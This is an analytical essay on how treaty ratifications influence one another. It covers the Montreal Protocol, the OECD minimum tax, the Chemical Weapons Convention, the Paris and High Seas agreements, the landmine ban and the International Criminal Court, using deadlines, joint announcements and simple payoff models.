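If the Montreal Protocol tipped, each ratification should have brought others forward. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tried to measure this. He modelled the treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. He used the actual ratification dates to estimate how much other states' ratifications hastened or delayed a government's decision. He then changed parts of the model to see how the predicted dates would move.

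Bellelli and colleagues found that countries ratified sooner when others had done so. The effect shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12%, or 208 days, which implies that the average wait fell from about four years and nine months to a little over four years. Trade ties appear to have been the most important channel, accounting for a reduction of 11%. The other possible channels were concern for reputation and a sense of fairness.

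These effects are substantial, but most of the wait remained, so they fall well short of a cascade in which a few early members bring in everyone else. They also don't show how many states would never have joined without the others, which may matter more than a delay of seven months.

Shared causes are harder to rule out, as with any set of ratification dates. In the late 1980s, scientific evidence about the ozone layer grew stronger, and chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs. Either could have led many governments to ratify within months of one another. Several members of the European Community deposited their ratifications on the same day in December 1988, by arrangement. A statistician who saw only the dates might conclude that these countries had strongly influenced one another.

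Researchers can deal with this by giving more weight to ratifications by a country's main trading partners, since news about the ozone layer reaches everyone but losing access to a market hurts some countries more than others. They can also relate a country's decision only to earlier ratifications, which the decision can't have caused. Neither method is fully convincing, because countries that trade heavily with each other often have similar industries and incomes, and an earlier ratification may have the same cause as a later one. Wagner's approach has the advantage of an explicit model of how governments decide, but his estimate is only as reliable as the model's account of how benefits would have grown anyway.

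A dispute between two large powers can provide better evidence. The European Union supported the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which regulates trade in genetically modified organisms, and the United States opposed it. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study in which countries tended to side with whichever power they depended on more, economically or diplomatically. A worldwide cause can't easily explain why some countries moved towards the treaty and others away from it. Even so, a country that depends on the United States may share its views for other reasons, such as exporting the same crops.

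Other work on the Montreal Protocol is consistent with Wagner's. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested for several forms of interdependence and rejected free-riding as a reason for not ratifying. Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2023), in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, studied more than one treaty and advised supporters to secure early ratification by key states. An earlier version of their study estimated that a country's probability of ratifying rises by up to 80% if all its neighbours ratify. Some of that increase probably reflects circumstances that neighbours share.

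### The global minimum tax

In October 2021, more than 130 governments agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran the negotiations. Governments had long competed for investment by cutting company taxes, and each feared that companies would leave if it raised its rate alone.

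The designers dealt with this fear by letting other governments collect whatever tax a low-tax country gave up. Take a company that earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It owes another €10 million to reach the minimum, and the rules settle who receives it:

1. The country where the company made the profit can collect the €10 million through a domestic minimum tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect it.
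3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide it among themselves. This backstop is known as the undertaxed profits rule.

Once enough countries have adopted the rules, a low tax rate no longer attracts the company, which pays the 15% anyway. A government that refuses to adopt them loses revenue to other governments. Early adoptions can therefore lead other countries to follow without any tariffs, and dozens of countries had adopted the rules by 2025.

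The United States helped negotiate the deal, but Congress did not pass the laws needed to adopt it. The backstop would have let other countries tax American companies' profits, including profits earned in the United States. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States and told the Treasury to prepare countermeasures. In May, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries that used the backstop, by 5 percentage points a year up to a total of 20.

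The threat of a tax increase was enough to win an exemption. In June 2025, the other members of the Group of Seven (G7) large economies agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the second and third rules, and Congress dropped the tax increase from the bill. In January 2026, the wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption as part of what it called a side-by-side system. American companies still owe the domestic minimum taxes of the countries where they operate. But if a country has no such tax, no foreign government can collect the difference from them.

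### Why retaliation worked against one agreement

The United States was among the first countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol, in April 1988, and the largest markets had all joined by the time the protocol's trade limits began. An outsider that retaliated would have cut itself off from most of its customers. With the minimum tax, the United States was itself the outsider. It had the world's largest economy and was home to many of the companies that the rules were meant to reach.

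The order of joining can determine whether countries stay in the agreement, as a change to Barrett and Dannenberg's game shows. In this variant of the version with high gains from trade, one of the five countries, L, is worth three times as much to each of the others as an ordinary partner. If all four small countries have joined and L has not, each member gains 9 from free trade with the other three, at 3 each, but loses 9 from a trade war with L. It would also gain 3 by free-riding, so it does better to leave. If L and one small country join first, a third country that joins gains 12 from free trade with them and loses 6 from trade wars with the other two. This net gain of 6 exceeds the free-riding gain, so it joins, and the others follow.

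In this example, L's place in the sequence matters more than the number of members. The example also suggests that a large outsider might refuse to join because it can expect the others to give way first, even though it would lose if they held firm. The model leaves out the option the G7 chose, which was to keep the agreement and excuse the largest outsider from part of it.

The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties were also harder to retaliate against than the tax rules. Members gave up little by refusing to trade in CFCs, since they were going to stop using them anyway. An outsider that refused to sell them CFCs in response would have done them no harm, and broader retaliation would have risked far more trade than CFCs were worth. American chemical producers had also come to see opportunities in a worldwide phase-out of CFCs. The tax rules, by contrast, took money directly from foreign companies,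 which gave those companies a strong reason to lobby their government, and the United States could respond with taxes on a much larger scale.

Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences decided the outcome. Size probably mattered most, but an outsider as large as the United States might have tolerated a penalty that cost its companies less. The members might also have resisted its threats if they had been defending something they valued more than the backstop. The payment that helped to bring in China and India would have been hard to repeat, since the United States objected mainly to foreign governments taxing its companies.

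Other countries can also get the exemption if their tax systems meet its conditions. Only the United States qualified when the deal was made in January 2026, but any large economy that dislikes the backstop now has a reason to seek the same terms instead of adopting the rules in full.

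## Public deadlines and joint announcements

A trade penalty applies for as long as a state stays outside a treaty, whereas a deadline gives the state a reason to ratify by a particular date. This matters because many governments that have not ratified a treaty do not oppose it. They have signed it and sent it to a ministry for review, but have more urgent bills to put before parliament.

### How a date speeds up domestic approval

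Suppose a willing government values treaty membership at 5. Getting the treaty through parliament this year would take political effort it counts as a loss of 3, because other bills would have to wait, but next year the loss would be only 1. A reluctant government would lose the same amounts by ratifying, and it values membership at −6. Suppose also that any state loses 4 if it misses a certain date, perhaps because it will have no vote at the first meeting of the treaty's members.

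| | Join this year | Join next year | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing government, no deadline | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Willing government, deadline | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Reluctant government, no deadline | −9 | −7 | 0 |
| Reluctant government, deadline | −9 | −11 | −4 |

The deadline makes the willing government join a year earlier. The reluctant one stays out with or without the deadline, and would join only if it stood to lose more than 9 by missing the date. If it did join, the record would show a ratification shortly before the deadline, just as it would for the willing government. To tell the two apart, we need to know what each government and its legislature said and did beforehand.

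Until a treaty meets its threshold for entry into force and the countdown begins, a reluctant state may hope that the treaty will fail. After that, the state knows the treaty will take effect whether or not it joins, and ministers who favour joining can give parliament a deadline for acting.

Members often settle the voting rules, budget and committees at their first meeting, and usually only members can vote. Diplomats care more than legislators about having a say in these decisions, so the first meeting works best as a deadline for ratification when the foreign ministry can influence the parliamentary timetable.

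A summit puts pressure on heads of government directly. A president may tell ministries to hurry to avoid having nothing to announce at a ceremony where neighbouring countries are depositing their ratifications. But a president's promise at a summit does not bind the country's parliament.

A government that may lose an upcoming election has a reason to ratify a treaty first, because it may not get another chance. An election works best as a deadline when the government can approve the treaty by itself. If opponents in the legislature can block approval, an approaching election gives them a reason to stall until a new leader takes over.

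### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July 1996 | 58 states have ratified |
| 12 September 1996 | The US Senate calls off a planned vote |
| 31 October 1996 | Hungary deposits the 65th ratification, which starts the countdown |
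| 24 April 1997 | The US Senate approves the convention by 74 votes to 26 |
| 25 April 1997 | The United States and China deposit their ratifications |
| 29 April 1997 | The convention takes effect with 87 members |
| 5 November 1997 | Russia deposits its ratification |

Seven states ratified in the three months before Hungary's ratification met the threshold, and 22 in the six months after, so the monthly rate rose from about two to nearly four. The July figure comes from a minister's answer in the British parliament (Hansard, 1996), and the total of 87 comes from the Arms Control Association.

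When the countdown to entry into force began, the only two countries that openly possessed chemical weapons had not yet joined the convention. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) noted that the American and Russian governments fully supported the convention, but that the Republican Congress had doubts about it. President Clinton had sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee in 1995, opposed it. The Senate had planned to vote in September 1996, but the approaching election made approval harder. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the convention, and the administration, expecting to lose, asked for a postponement.

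The countdown gave the administration a new argument for ratifying by 29 April. If the United States met that date, it would be a member from the first day and could take part in the first conference in May, where members would elect an executive council and set up the inspection agency in The Hague. If it ratified later, it would become a member only 30 days after depositing its ratification and would miss the conference. Citizens of non-members could not expect to be hired as inspectors, who would visit chemical plants around the world.

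The convention also restricted trade with non-members. From the start, members had to get buyers in non-member states to certify that they would not use certain chemicals for weapons. After three years, members could no longer trade at all with non-members in listed chemicals that had some commercial uses but could also help to make weapons. The American chemical manufacturers' association, which supported ratification, estimated that its industry could lose up to $600 million a year in exports, or roughly 1% of the total. This argument mattered to Republicans who usually sided with business. But the full trade ban would not begin until April 2000, so delaying ratification by a few months would have cost exporters little. In April 1997, the United States mainly stood to lose influence over the new agency.

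Clinton also made concessions. In the week before the vote, he announced a reorganisation of the foreign policy agencies that Helms had wanted for years, and Helms let the convention go to the full Senate. The two parties agreed to attach 28 conditions to the approval, and Dole cited these conditions when he changed his position on 23 April. On the day of the vote, Clinton wrote to Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, promising that the United States would consider withdrawing if other members misused the convention's provisions on sharing technology. Lott then voted in favour, along with 28 other Republicans and all 45 Democrats.

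Helms had proposed further conditions that would have made the United States wait for Russia and several states suspected of having chemical weapons to ratify first. The Senate removed these conditions. If it had kept them, the United States would have missed the deadline, and Russian opponents of the convention could have cited the American absence.

Without the countdown, the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably have stayed in committee much longer. The test ban treaty offers a rough comparison, since Helms was still chairman when it reached the Senate in 1997, but it had no entry date to force a decision. The Senate took two years to vote on it and then rejected it, though senators also had stronger objections to it than to the convention. The Clinton administration already wanted the convention, and the deadline brought ratification forward. Some Republican senators changed their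 minds, but they had also won concessions, and it is hard to say how many would have voted yes because of the deadline alone.

Despite the deadline, the lower house of Russia's parliament put off its decision in April 1997, mainly because Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and could not afford to destroy them quickly. It approved the convention on 31 October, after the United States had joined and foreign governments had offered to help pay for the destruction. Russia became a member on 5 December, the last day of the members' second conference. It had missed the first conference but lost little because the delay was short.

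### The Paris Agreement

Negotiators adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in December 2015. It would take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. Its supporters did not expect it to take effect soon. According to Energy Policy Update's *U.S., China ratify Paris climate agreement* (2016), the UN climate secretariat would say only that entry into force before 2020 was conceivable.

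| Date in 2016 | Event | Parties | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Mostly small states have joined | 24 | About 1% |
| 3 September | The United States and China join | 26 | 39% |
| 21 September | 31 states join at a UN ceremony | 60 | 48% |
| 2 October | India joins | 62 | 52% |
| 5 October | The European Union, seven of its members, Canada and others join | More than 70 | Over 55% |
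| 4 November | The agreement takes effect | | |
| 8 November | The United States elects Donald Trump | | |

President Obama and President Xi handed their documents to the UN Secretary-General together in Hangzhou, China. They had announced in March that both countries would join that year, which gave other governments five months to plan. Because they acted together, neither president had to trust the other to follow, and each could tell critics at home that the largest competitor had accepted the agreement too. The United Nations (2016) put the two countries' combined share of emissions at nearly 38%, so once they had joined, a few more large emitters could meet the second condition.

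Obama said in Hangzhou that the United States and China were joining the Paris Agreement ahead of schedule so that it might also take effect early, according to the White House (2016). The UN Secretary-General then held a ceremony in New York on 21 September for governments to deposit their ratifications. Governments that were not ready could publicly promise there to join by the end of the year, according to a United Nations announcement.

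The European Union had campaigned for the agreement, which might now take effect without any European influence over its first decisions. The EU would normally have waited for all 28 member states to finish their own procedures before ratifying. But on 30 September, its environment ministers agreed that the EU could ratify at once, along with whichever members were ready. The European Parliament approved this on 4 October, and the EU deposited its ratification the next day.

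India is the country most likely to have changed its mind. In June, its foreign ministry said that early admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that control nuclear exports, would have helped it to move forward on the Paris Agreement. At the G20 summit in early September, an Indian official said that the country was not ready to ratify by the end of the year. But on 25 September, Prime Minister Modi announced that India would ratify on 2 October, Gandhi's birthday, although it had still not been admitted to the nuclear group. India had little to gain by holding out, because it produced only about 4% of emissions, and the EU, Canada, Japan and others could meet the emissions threshold without it. Its cabinet could also approve the agreement without a parliamentary vote, which helps explain why it moved so fast. India had already signed the agreement and set a climate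 target under it, so the announcement is clearer evidence that it changed its timing than that it changed its view of the agreement.

Public deadlines and joint announcements did not persuade every government to join the Paris Agreement quickly. Russia joined only in October 2019, and Turkey joined in October 2021, after foreign lenders had offered it several billion euros for climate projects.

The threat of having no vote at the first meeting also proved weak. Japan missed the 19 October cut-off and attended the members' first meeting in Marrakesh as an observer, although its parliament had approved the agreement a week earlier, on 8 November. But the members suspended their meeting and left the detailed rules to a working group open to every party to the UN climate convention. The group finished most of the rules in 2018. Japan therefore lost almost nothing by being late, and governments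 that remember this may take similar warnings less seriously.

### What early entry into force secured

Obama joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority, without asking the Senate, where he would not have found a two-thirds majority. This allowed him to finish before the election, but the next president could then also leave without asking the Senate.

The date the Paris Agreement entered into force still affected how quickly President Trump could leave. Once the agreement is in force, a party can give notice of withdrawal only after three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. If it had not been in force when Trump took office in January 2017, he could probably have taken back the American acceptance at once. That would also have lowered the share of emissions counted toward the threshold by about 18 percentage points. The other states that had joined by 5 October accounted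 for roughly 40%, well short of the threshold.

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the withdrawal did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the next election. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021, 107 days after leaving. Trump gave notice a second time in January 2025. The three-year wait before a member can give notice had already passed, so the United States left in January 2026.

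Early entry into force kept the United States formally in the Paris Agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term. It did not preserve American climate policy, since his administration repealed the main federal limits on power station emissions while the country was still a member. Without the election to hurry them, most of the same governments would probably have joined within two or three years, but an American exit during that time might have given some of them a reason to wait.

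### The campaign for the High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty, an agreement on biodiversity in waters beyond any country's control, allows its members to create protected areas there. It needed 60 ratifications to take effect. Palau was the first to ratify, in January 2024. Fourteen months later, only 21 countries had done so, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron presents eight objectives for United Nations Ocean Conference in Nice* (2025). The French president wanted to reach 60 around the time of the conference, which France was hosting with Costa Rica in June 2025.

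The pace of ratification then rose and fell with the calendar:

| Period | New ratifications | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 21 | 1.5 |
| To 13 June 2025, the end of the Nice conference | 29 | 12 |
| To 19 September 2025, when the treaty met its threshold | 10 | 3 |
| To 17 January 2026, when it took effect | 23 | 6 |
| To 23 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly | 17 | 2 |
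| To 26 November 2026, shortly before the cut-off for the first meeting | 10 | 5 |

These averages probably exaggerate how much the events sped up ratification. A government that finishes its domestic procedures in April may wait until June to ratify so that its president can hand over the ratification at a ceremony. Some of the June ratifications would therefore have come slightly earlier without the event. But such delays cannot account for all 29, since so few states had ratified in the previous year.

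In Nice, Macron announced more ratifications than the UN had received. The Standard's *Oceans protection treaty could take effect from January Macron says* reported his count as 55 completed, about 15 with a definite date and another 15 due by the end of the year. The United Nations' *UN ocean summit in Nice closes with wave of commitments* put the total at 50 when the conference closed, including 19 from that week. The campaign had missed its target but had obtained dated promises. Agence Europe reported that Macron's envoy, Olivier Poivre d'Arvor, predicted 70 countries would have ratified by a ceremony in New York on 23 September. By the end of that day, the total was just under 70.

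### Who joined after the threshold

More than 20 states joined during the 120-day countdown to the treaty's entry into force, when their ratifications were no longer needed for it to take effect. *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that the dates fall into clusters. Fourteen states, including Mexico, Kenya and the Philippines, ratified between 20 September and 1 October, most of them during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. No state ratified for the next two months, and then Kiribati, Japan, China, Brazil and Iceland ratified between 9 and 17 December.

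A rule in the treaty may explain the December cluster. The treaty takes effect for a late joiner 30 days after that state ratifies, so a state had to ratify by 18 December to be a member when the treaty first took effect on 17 January. Iceland ratified on 17 December and was a member from the first day, while Ecuador ratified on 22 December and had to wait until 21 January. But governments also tend to finish pending business before the end of the year, so the dates alone can't show that they were aiming for the first day.

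Japan and China both used an exception the treaty allows to exclude material collected before they joined from its rules on marine genetic resources. China also declared that the treaty could not affect its territorial claims and that members should make every effort to decide by consensus. These declarations show that China still has worries about the treaty and wants a say in how its members run it. China has since offered to host the treaty's secretariat, in competition with Chile and Belgium.

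Ratifications slowed again once the treaty was in force. The University of Oxford (2026) counted 93 in August, only ten more than in January. Germany, Canada, Australia and three other countries then joined in a single week in September, bringing the total to 100. The High Seas Alliance, which campaigns for the treaty, told the remaining governments in *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) that they would have no seat at the table if they did not ratify.

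### A vote at the first meeting

The members of the high seas treaty meet for the first time in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. Ratification takes effect after 30 days, so a state had to ratify by 12 December 2026 to have a vote from the opening day. Cremers, Rochette and Gordon (2025) predicted in *The high seas biodiversity treaty* that this deadline would prompt a wave of ratifications before the meeting.

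The agenda includes the secretariat's location, the rules of procedure, the treaty's finances and its scientific body. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* shows why the number of early members from each region matters. If members cannot agree on who should host the secretariat, they will decide by a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot. Rules on sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources need a three-quarters majority. When the article appeared, 22 of the 104 members were African, or 21%. Six more African ratifications would have raised that share above a quarter, enough to block a three-quarters vote if the African members voted together. Ratifications from other regions reduce the share, so a region whose states delay ratifying can lose influence without losing members.

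Nigeria ratified on 24 November. South Africa, which had helped negotiate the treaty and signed it in June 2025, seemed certain to miss the date. Daily Maverick's *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* (2026) reported that the cabinet took nearly 400 days to approve the treaty and the environment ministry took another 75 days to send it to parliament. The chair of the parliamentary committee said the ministry had not asked for urgent treatment, so the committee planned its briefings for 2027. Poivre d'Arvor named South Africa at the top of a public list of maritime countries that had not ratified, but by then parliament had almost no sitting days left.

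Peru was in a similar position. On 1 December, La República's *Tratado de Alta Mar* (2026) reported that the Senate still had to debate the treaty and approve it with at least 31 of its 60 votes. Nine senators from four parties, keen to meet the deadline, had asked the foreign minister to send the documents urgently because they could not start work without them.

Both governments say they want to join, so missing a deadline is not good evidence of opposition, nor is meeting one good evidence of a change of mind. Joining late also has limited consequences. A state that ratifies in February 2027 can vote at every later meeting, and observers can speak but not vote in New York. The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* notes that members cannot approve the first protected areas until their second meeting at the earliest. Being late could matter more if the first meeting fixes voting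 rules or elects committees that are hard to change afterwards.

Ratifying quickly can also cause problems. *Considerations concerning state ratification of the BBNJ Agreement*, a 2025 review, predicted that most states would ratify first and pass the necessary laws later, because their duties on genetic resources were still unclear. Some early members may therefore vote in New York for measures they lack the means to carry out.

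Without the conference in Nice and the dates that followed, the treaty would probably have taken effect a year or more later. Cremers and her colleagues cite research that recent environmental treaties took an average of four years from signature to entry into force, and ocean treaties about twice as long. The High Seas Treaty took two years and four months. France's lobbying accounts for some of the difference, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the dates France chose. The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it. Cater (2025) reported in *The world just got closer to an ocean-saving treaty* that other leaders made their promises in Nice despite American opposition, and neither the countdown nor the first meeting has brought the United States any closer to joining.

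## Going ahead without the most powerful states

Supporters of the High Seas Treaty hoped that the United States would join, but they did not need it to. Supporters of some other treaties have gone ahead knowing that the most powerful states opposed them. Their strategy is to bind the willing states first and hope that the others move later. Plans for middle powers to start an agreement on frontier AI follow the same strategy. Such a treaty may put pressure on the states that stay out in three ways. Governments and courts may come to treat its rule as law for everyone. Stigma may make the banned conduct embarrassing even for states that never accepted the ban. A powerful state may also become isolated if its allies' treaty duties stop them from helping it.

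Some years later, the powerful state may have joined, changed its conduct without joining, or done neither. A ratification is easy to observe, though the earlier members may not have caused it. A change in conduct is harder to interpret because the state may have had its own reasons. The change is better evidence of the treaty's influence if it started after the treaty began and continued even once it became a disadvantage to the state.

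Going ahead without the most powerful states is least risky when members benefit regardless of who else joins. A government that stops laying landmines and clears its own fields protects its farmers even if other countries keep their mines. But a government that fears invasion loses a means of defence when it gives up mines, and gets little in return if the likely invader stays outside the treaty.

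### How the landmine ban left the consensus forum

The 1997 landmine convention, also called the Ottawa convention, bans mines that explode when a person steps on or touches them. Governments first tried to deal with these mines under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The treaty's review conference ended in May 1996 with new restrictions but no ban.

Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. The Canadian government worked with a core group of small and medium-sized states that included Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria wrote the first draft, and others hosted rounds of talks. The group also worked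 closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

The United States, Britain and France preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision, as India had just done with the test ban. The core group refused and held the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had already endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban could take part fully, and the conference could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. Sceptical states could therefore argue about details but not prevent a ban.

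The United States joined the Oslo talks on a landmine ban late and asked for an exception for the mines defending South Korea. It also proposed that the treaty should not take effect until all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had ratified it or, alternatively, that countries that joined could delay some of their duties for nine years. The other delegations refused, and President Clinton announced that he would not sign. If they had accepted the American ratification requirement, the convention would still not be in force, because China, Russia and the United States have never joined.

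The convention instead needed 40 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. In December 1997, 122 states signed it, so ratification by about a third of them was enough. Burkina Faso deposited the fortieth ratification in September 1998.

Some reluctant powers did join. Britain and France dropped their preference for negotiating in the Conference on Disarmament in the middle of 1997, after elections brought new governments to power. Britain's Labour Party had promised action against landmines in its election manifesto, so the core group's progress may have affected when Britain changed its position more than whether it did. Japan, which relies on the United States for its defence, also signed.

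### What states outside the convention did

The United States moved a long way towards following the ban. It laid many mines in the 1991 Gulf War but has hardly used any since, and it stopped producing them in 1997. After Norway, Italy and Spain joined the convention, it also removed mines it had stored there, which is fairly direct evidence that its allies' membership constrained it. In 2014, President Obama limited the use of these mines to the Korean peninsula.

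The convention can't have caused all of this, since Congress stopped exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The change was also easy to reverse. President Trump cancelled Obama's policy in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

China once had an estimated 110 million anti-personnel mines, and in 2014 its officials put the stockpile at under five million. Many of the destroyed mines were probably old, so China may have given up little by destroying them. More than 50 countries used to produce the mines, but only about a dozen still do, and open trade in them has almost ended.

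Russia is the clearest example of a state outside the Mine Ban Convention that has not followed its rules. Russian forces have laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Myanmar's army has also used mines in nearly every year since the convention took effect. States outside the convention have mostly followed its rules where they had little need for mines, and have shown the least restraint in wars where commanders thought mines were useful.

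### Five members leave

Russia did not join the convention, but its neighbours gradually did. According to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia acceded in 2004 and Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland followed in 2012. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, all five began to reconsider their membership.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
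| 18 March 2025 | The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announce plans to withdraw |
| 1 April 2025 | Finland announces that it will withdraw too |
| 27 June 2025 | The three Baltic states deposit their withdrawals together |
| 10 July 2025 | Finland deposits its withdrawal |
| 20 August 2025 | Poland deposits its withdrawal |
| 27 December 2025 | The Baltic withdrawals take effect |
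| 10 January 2026 | Finland's withdrawal takes effect |
| 20 February 2026 | Poland's withdrawal takes effect |

*Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines* (Baltic Sentinel) reported the joint statement of 18 March, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, listed the dates when the withdrawals would take effect. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the five exits as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, though the Ottawa Treaty had more than 160 members.

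Acting together can make leaving easier, just as it can make joining easier. Suppose each of the five states gains 3 in security by leaving, but other governments' blame imposes a fixed total loss of 10, shared equally among the leavers. A state that leaves alone ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. Two leavers get −2 each, and three still lose slightly. Four gain 0.5 each, and if the fifth follows, all five gain 1 each. No state would leave alone, but if four announce their exit jointly, all four benefit and the fifth benefits from following.

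The real withdrawals look like this example, but they also had an obvious shared cause, the threat from Russia, which all five governments cited. Finland had begun to study withdrawal in 2024, before the other four announced theirs. The joint statement and the joint deposit by the Baltic states show that the governments coordinated their timing, but not that any of the five would otherwise have stayed. The threat did not lead every country bordering Russia to withdraw. Norway, which had helped lead the campaign for the ban, chose to remain a member.

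In a statement by Mines Action Canada (2025), Tamar Gabelnick, the director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, accused the five of bad faith for withdrawing just when a conflict might be coming, since the purpose of such a treaty is to limit how states fight. The convention's exit rule encouraged this timing. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war by then remains bound until the war ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, which was already at war, could not leave in time to use mines legally. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no clause that allows this.

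Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* argues that Russia's use of mines as a non-member changed how its neighbours judged the risk of disarming on their own. Starting without Russia had worked while these governments thought a war unlikely. The conduct of a powerful state outside a treaty can therefore lead members that joined without it to withdraw. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) warns that the withdrawals put civilians at risk.

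### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. At the conference in Rome that created it in July 1998, negotiators tried harder to satisfy the United States than those in Oslo had, and accepted some American proposals on how to define the crimes. The United States still voted against the court's statute. Bedont and Matas (1998), in *Negotiating for an International Criminal Court*, report that it had requested the vote itself and was one of only seven states opposed. According to Georgetown Law Library's *International Criminal Court*, 120 countries voted to adopt the statute.

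The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications to take effect, and 56 states had ratified it by early April 2002. Ten more deposited their ratifications together at a ceremony on 11 April. Because the total went from 56 to 66 at once, no single state provided the deciding ratification, and opponents could not single out one government for bringing the court into being.

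Simmons (2009) notes in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* that more than half the world's states joined the court within eight years of the first ratification, despite opposition from the United States, Russia, China, India and, to a lesser extent, France. France did ratify, in June 2000, but it had first won a concession. Negotiators had added a clause that let a new member refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, and France used it.

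### The American campaign for immunity agreements

Staying outside the International Criminal Court did not fully protect Americans from prosecution, because the court can try citizens of any country for crimes committed on a member's territory. So from 2002, the Bush administration asked governments to sign bilateral agreements promising not to hand over Americans to the court. It relied on Article 98 of the court's statute, which bars the court from asking a state to surrender someone if that would break certain other agreements.

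Congress backed the request with a law that cut off military aid to court members that refused. In June 2003, VOA reported that more than 50 countries had signed and three dozen risked losing aid. By November, 70 had signed, according to OODA Loop (2003). The Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007) records that in May 2005 Angola became the hundredth country to sign.

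These totals exaggerate the campaign's success, since many of the signatories had never joined the court. Its results among members are clearer in Latin America and the Caribbean, where the research service listed every country's position in March 2007:

| Position of the region's 22 members of the court | Number |
|---|---|
| Had an immunity agreement in force | 9 |
| Had no agreement in force and faced aid cuts | 12 |
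| Had no agreement but were exempt as a close military ally (Argentina) | 1 |

More members accepted the aid cuts than gave in, but the sums were small for most of them. In the year before the cuts, the 12 countries together received about $4.65 million for military training, which paid to train 771 people. A second law restricted economic aid from the 2005 budget year. That aid was worth more. The countries affected received at least $42.6 million in 2004, including $11.4 million for Mexico, which still ratified the statute in October 2005. We can't tell from this how many governments would have resisted a threat to their main source of trade or protection.

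The penalties also hurt the United States. It lost contact with foreign officers who would have trained there, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said punishing important allies was "sort of the same as shooting ourselves in the foot", according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2006, Congress ended the ban on training aid. The next month, President Bush waived the restrictions on economic aid for 14 countries. The court had about 90 members when the campaign reached 70 agreements, and 104 by March 2007.

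The European Union opposed the American campaign for immunity agreements. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign, complained that the EU gave countries hoping to join it an "unfair choice" by insisting that they do nothing to weaken the court. Romania signed an immunity agreement in August 2002, drew criticism from the EU, and never ratified it. Latvia refused to sign one even while its troops were serving alongside Americans in Iraq, according to Global Dispatches' *The Trump Administration Just Declared War on the International Criminal Court*.

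Interests do not seem to explain every refusal. Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, found that American power and the threat of sanctions led some states to sign, but many that refused stressed the court's moral value. States with a strong rule of law at home also stressed the importance of keeping their word. Kelley concludes that ratification constrains states and also reveals which ones were already willing. If she is right, early ratifications make a coalition harder to break up later, even if they never bring in the most powerful state.

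### Following the states they depend on

Governments deciding whether to join the court had to consider their relations with other states as well as with the United States. In *Dependence Networks and the International Criminal Court*, Goodliffe, Hawkins and colleagues (2012) tested whether governments followed the states in their "dependence network", meaning those that control resources they value. They measured dependence by trade, military alliances and shared membership of international organisations. Using statistical models, they found that governments were more likely to commit to the court when the states they depended on had done so.

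Such a measure differs from counting members. As a simplified example, suppose a country does 50% of its trade with European members of the court, 30% with the United States and 20% with other non-members. Weighted by trade alone, half its network has joined. If a non-member that accounts for 10% of its trade ratifies, the share rises to 60%. If ten states it hardly trades with ratified instead, the court's membership would grow by ten but the share would barely change.

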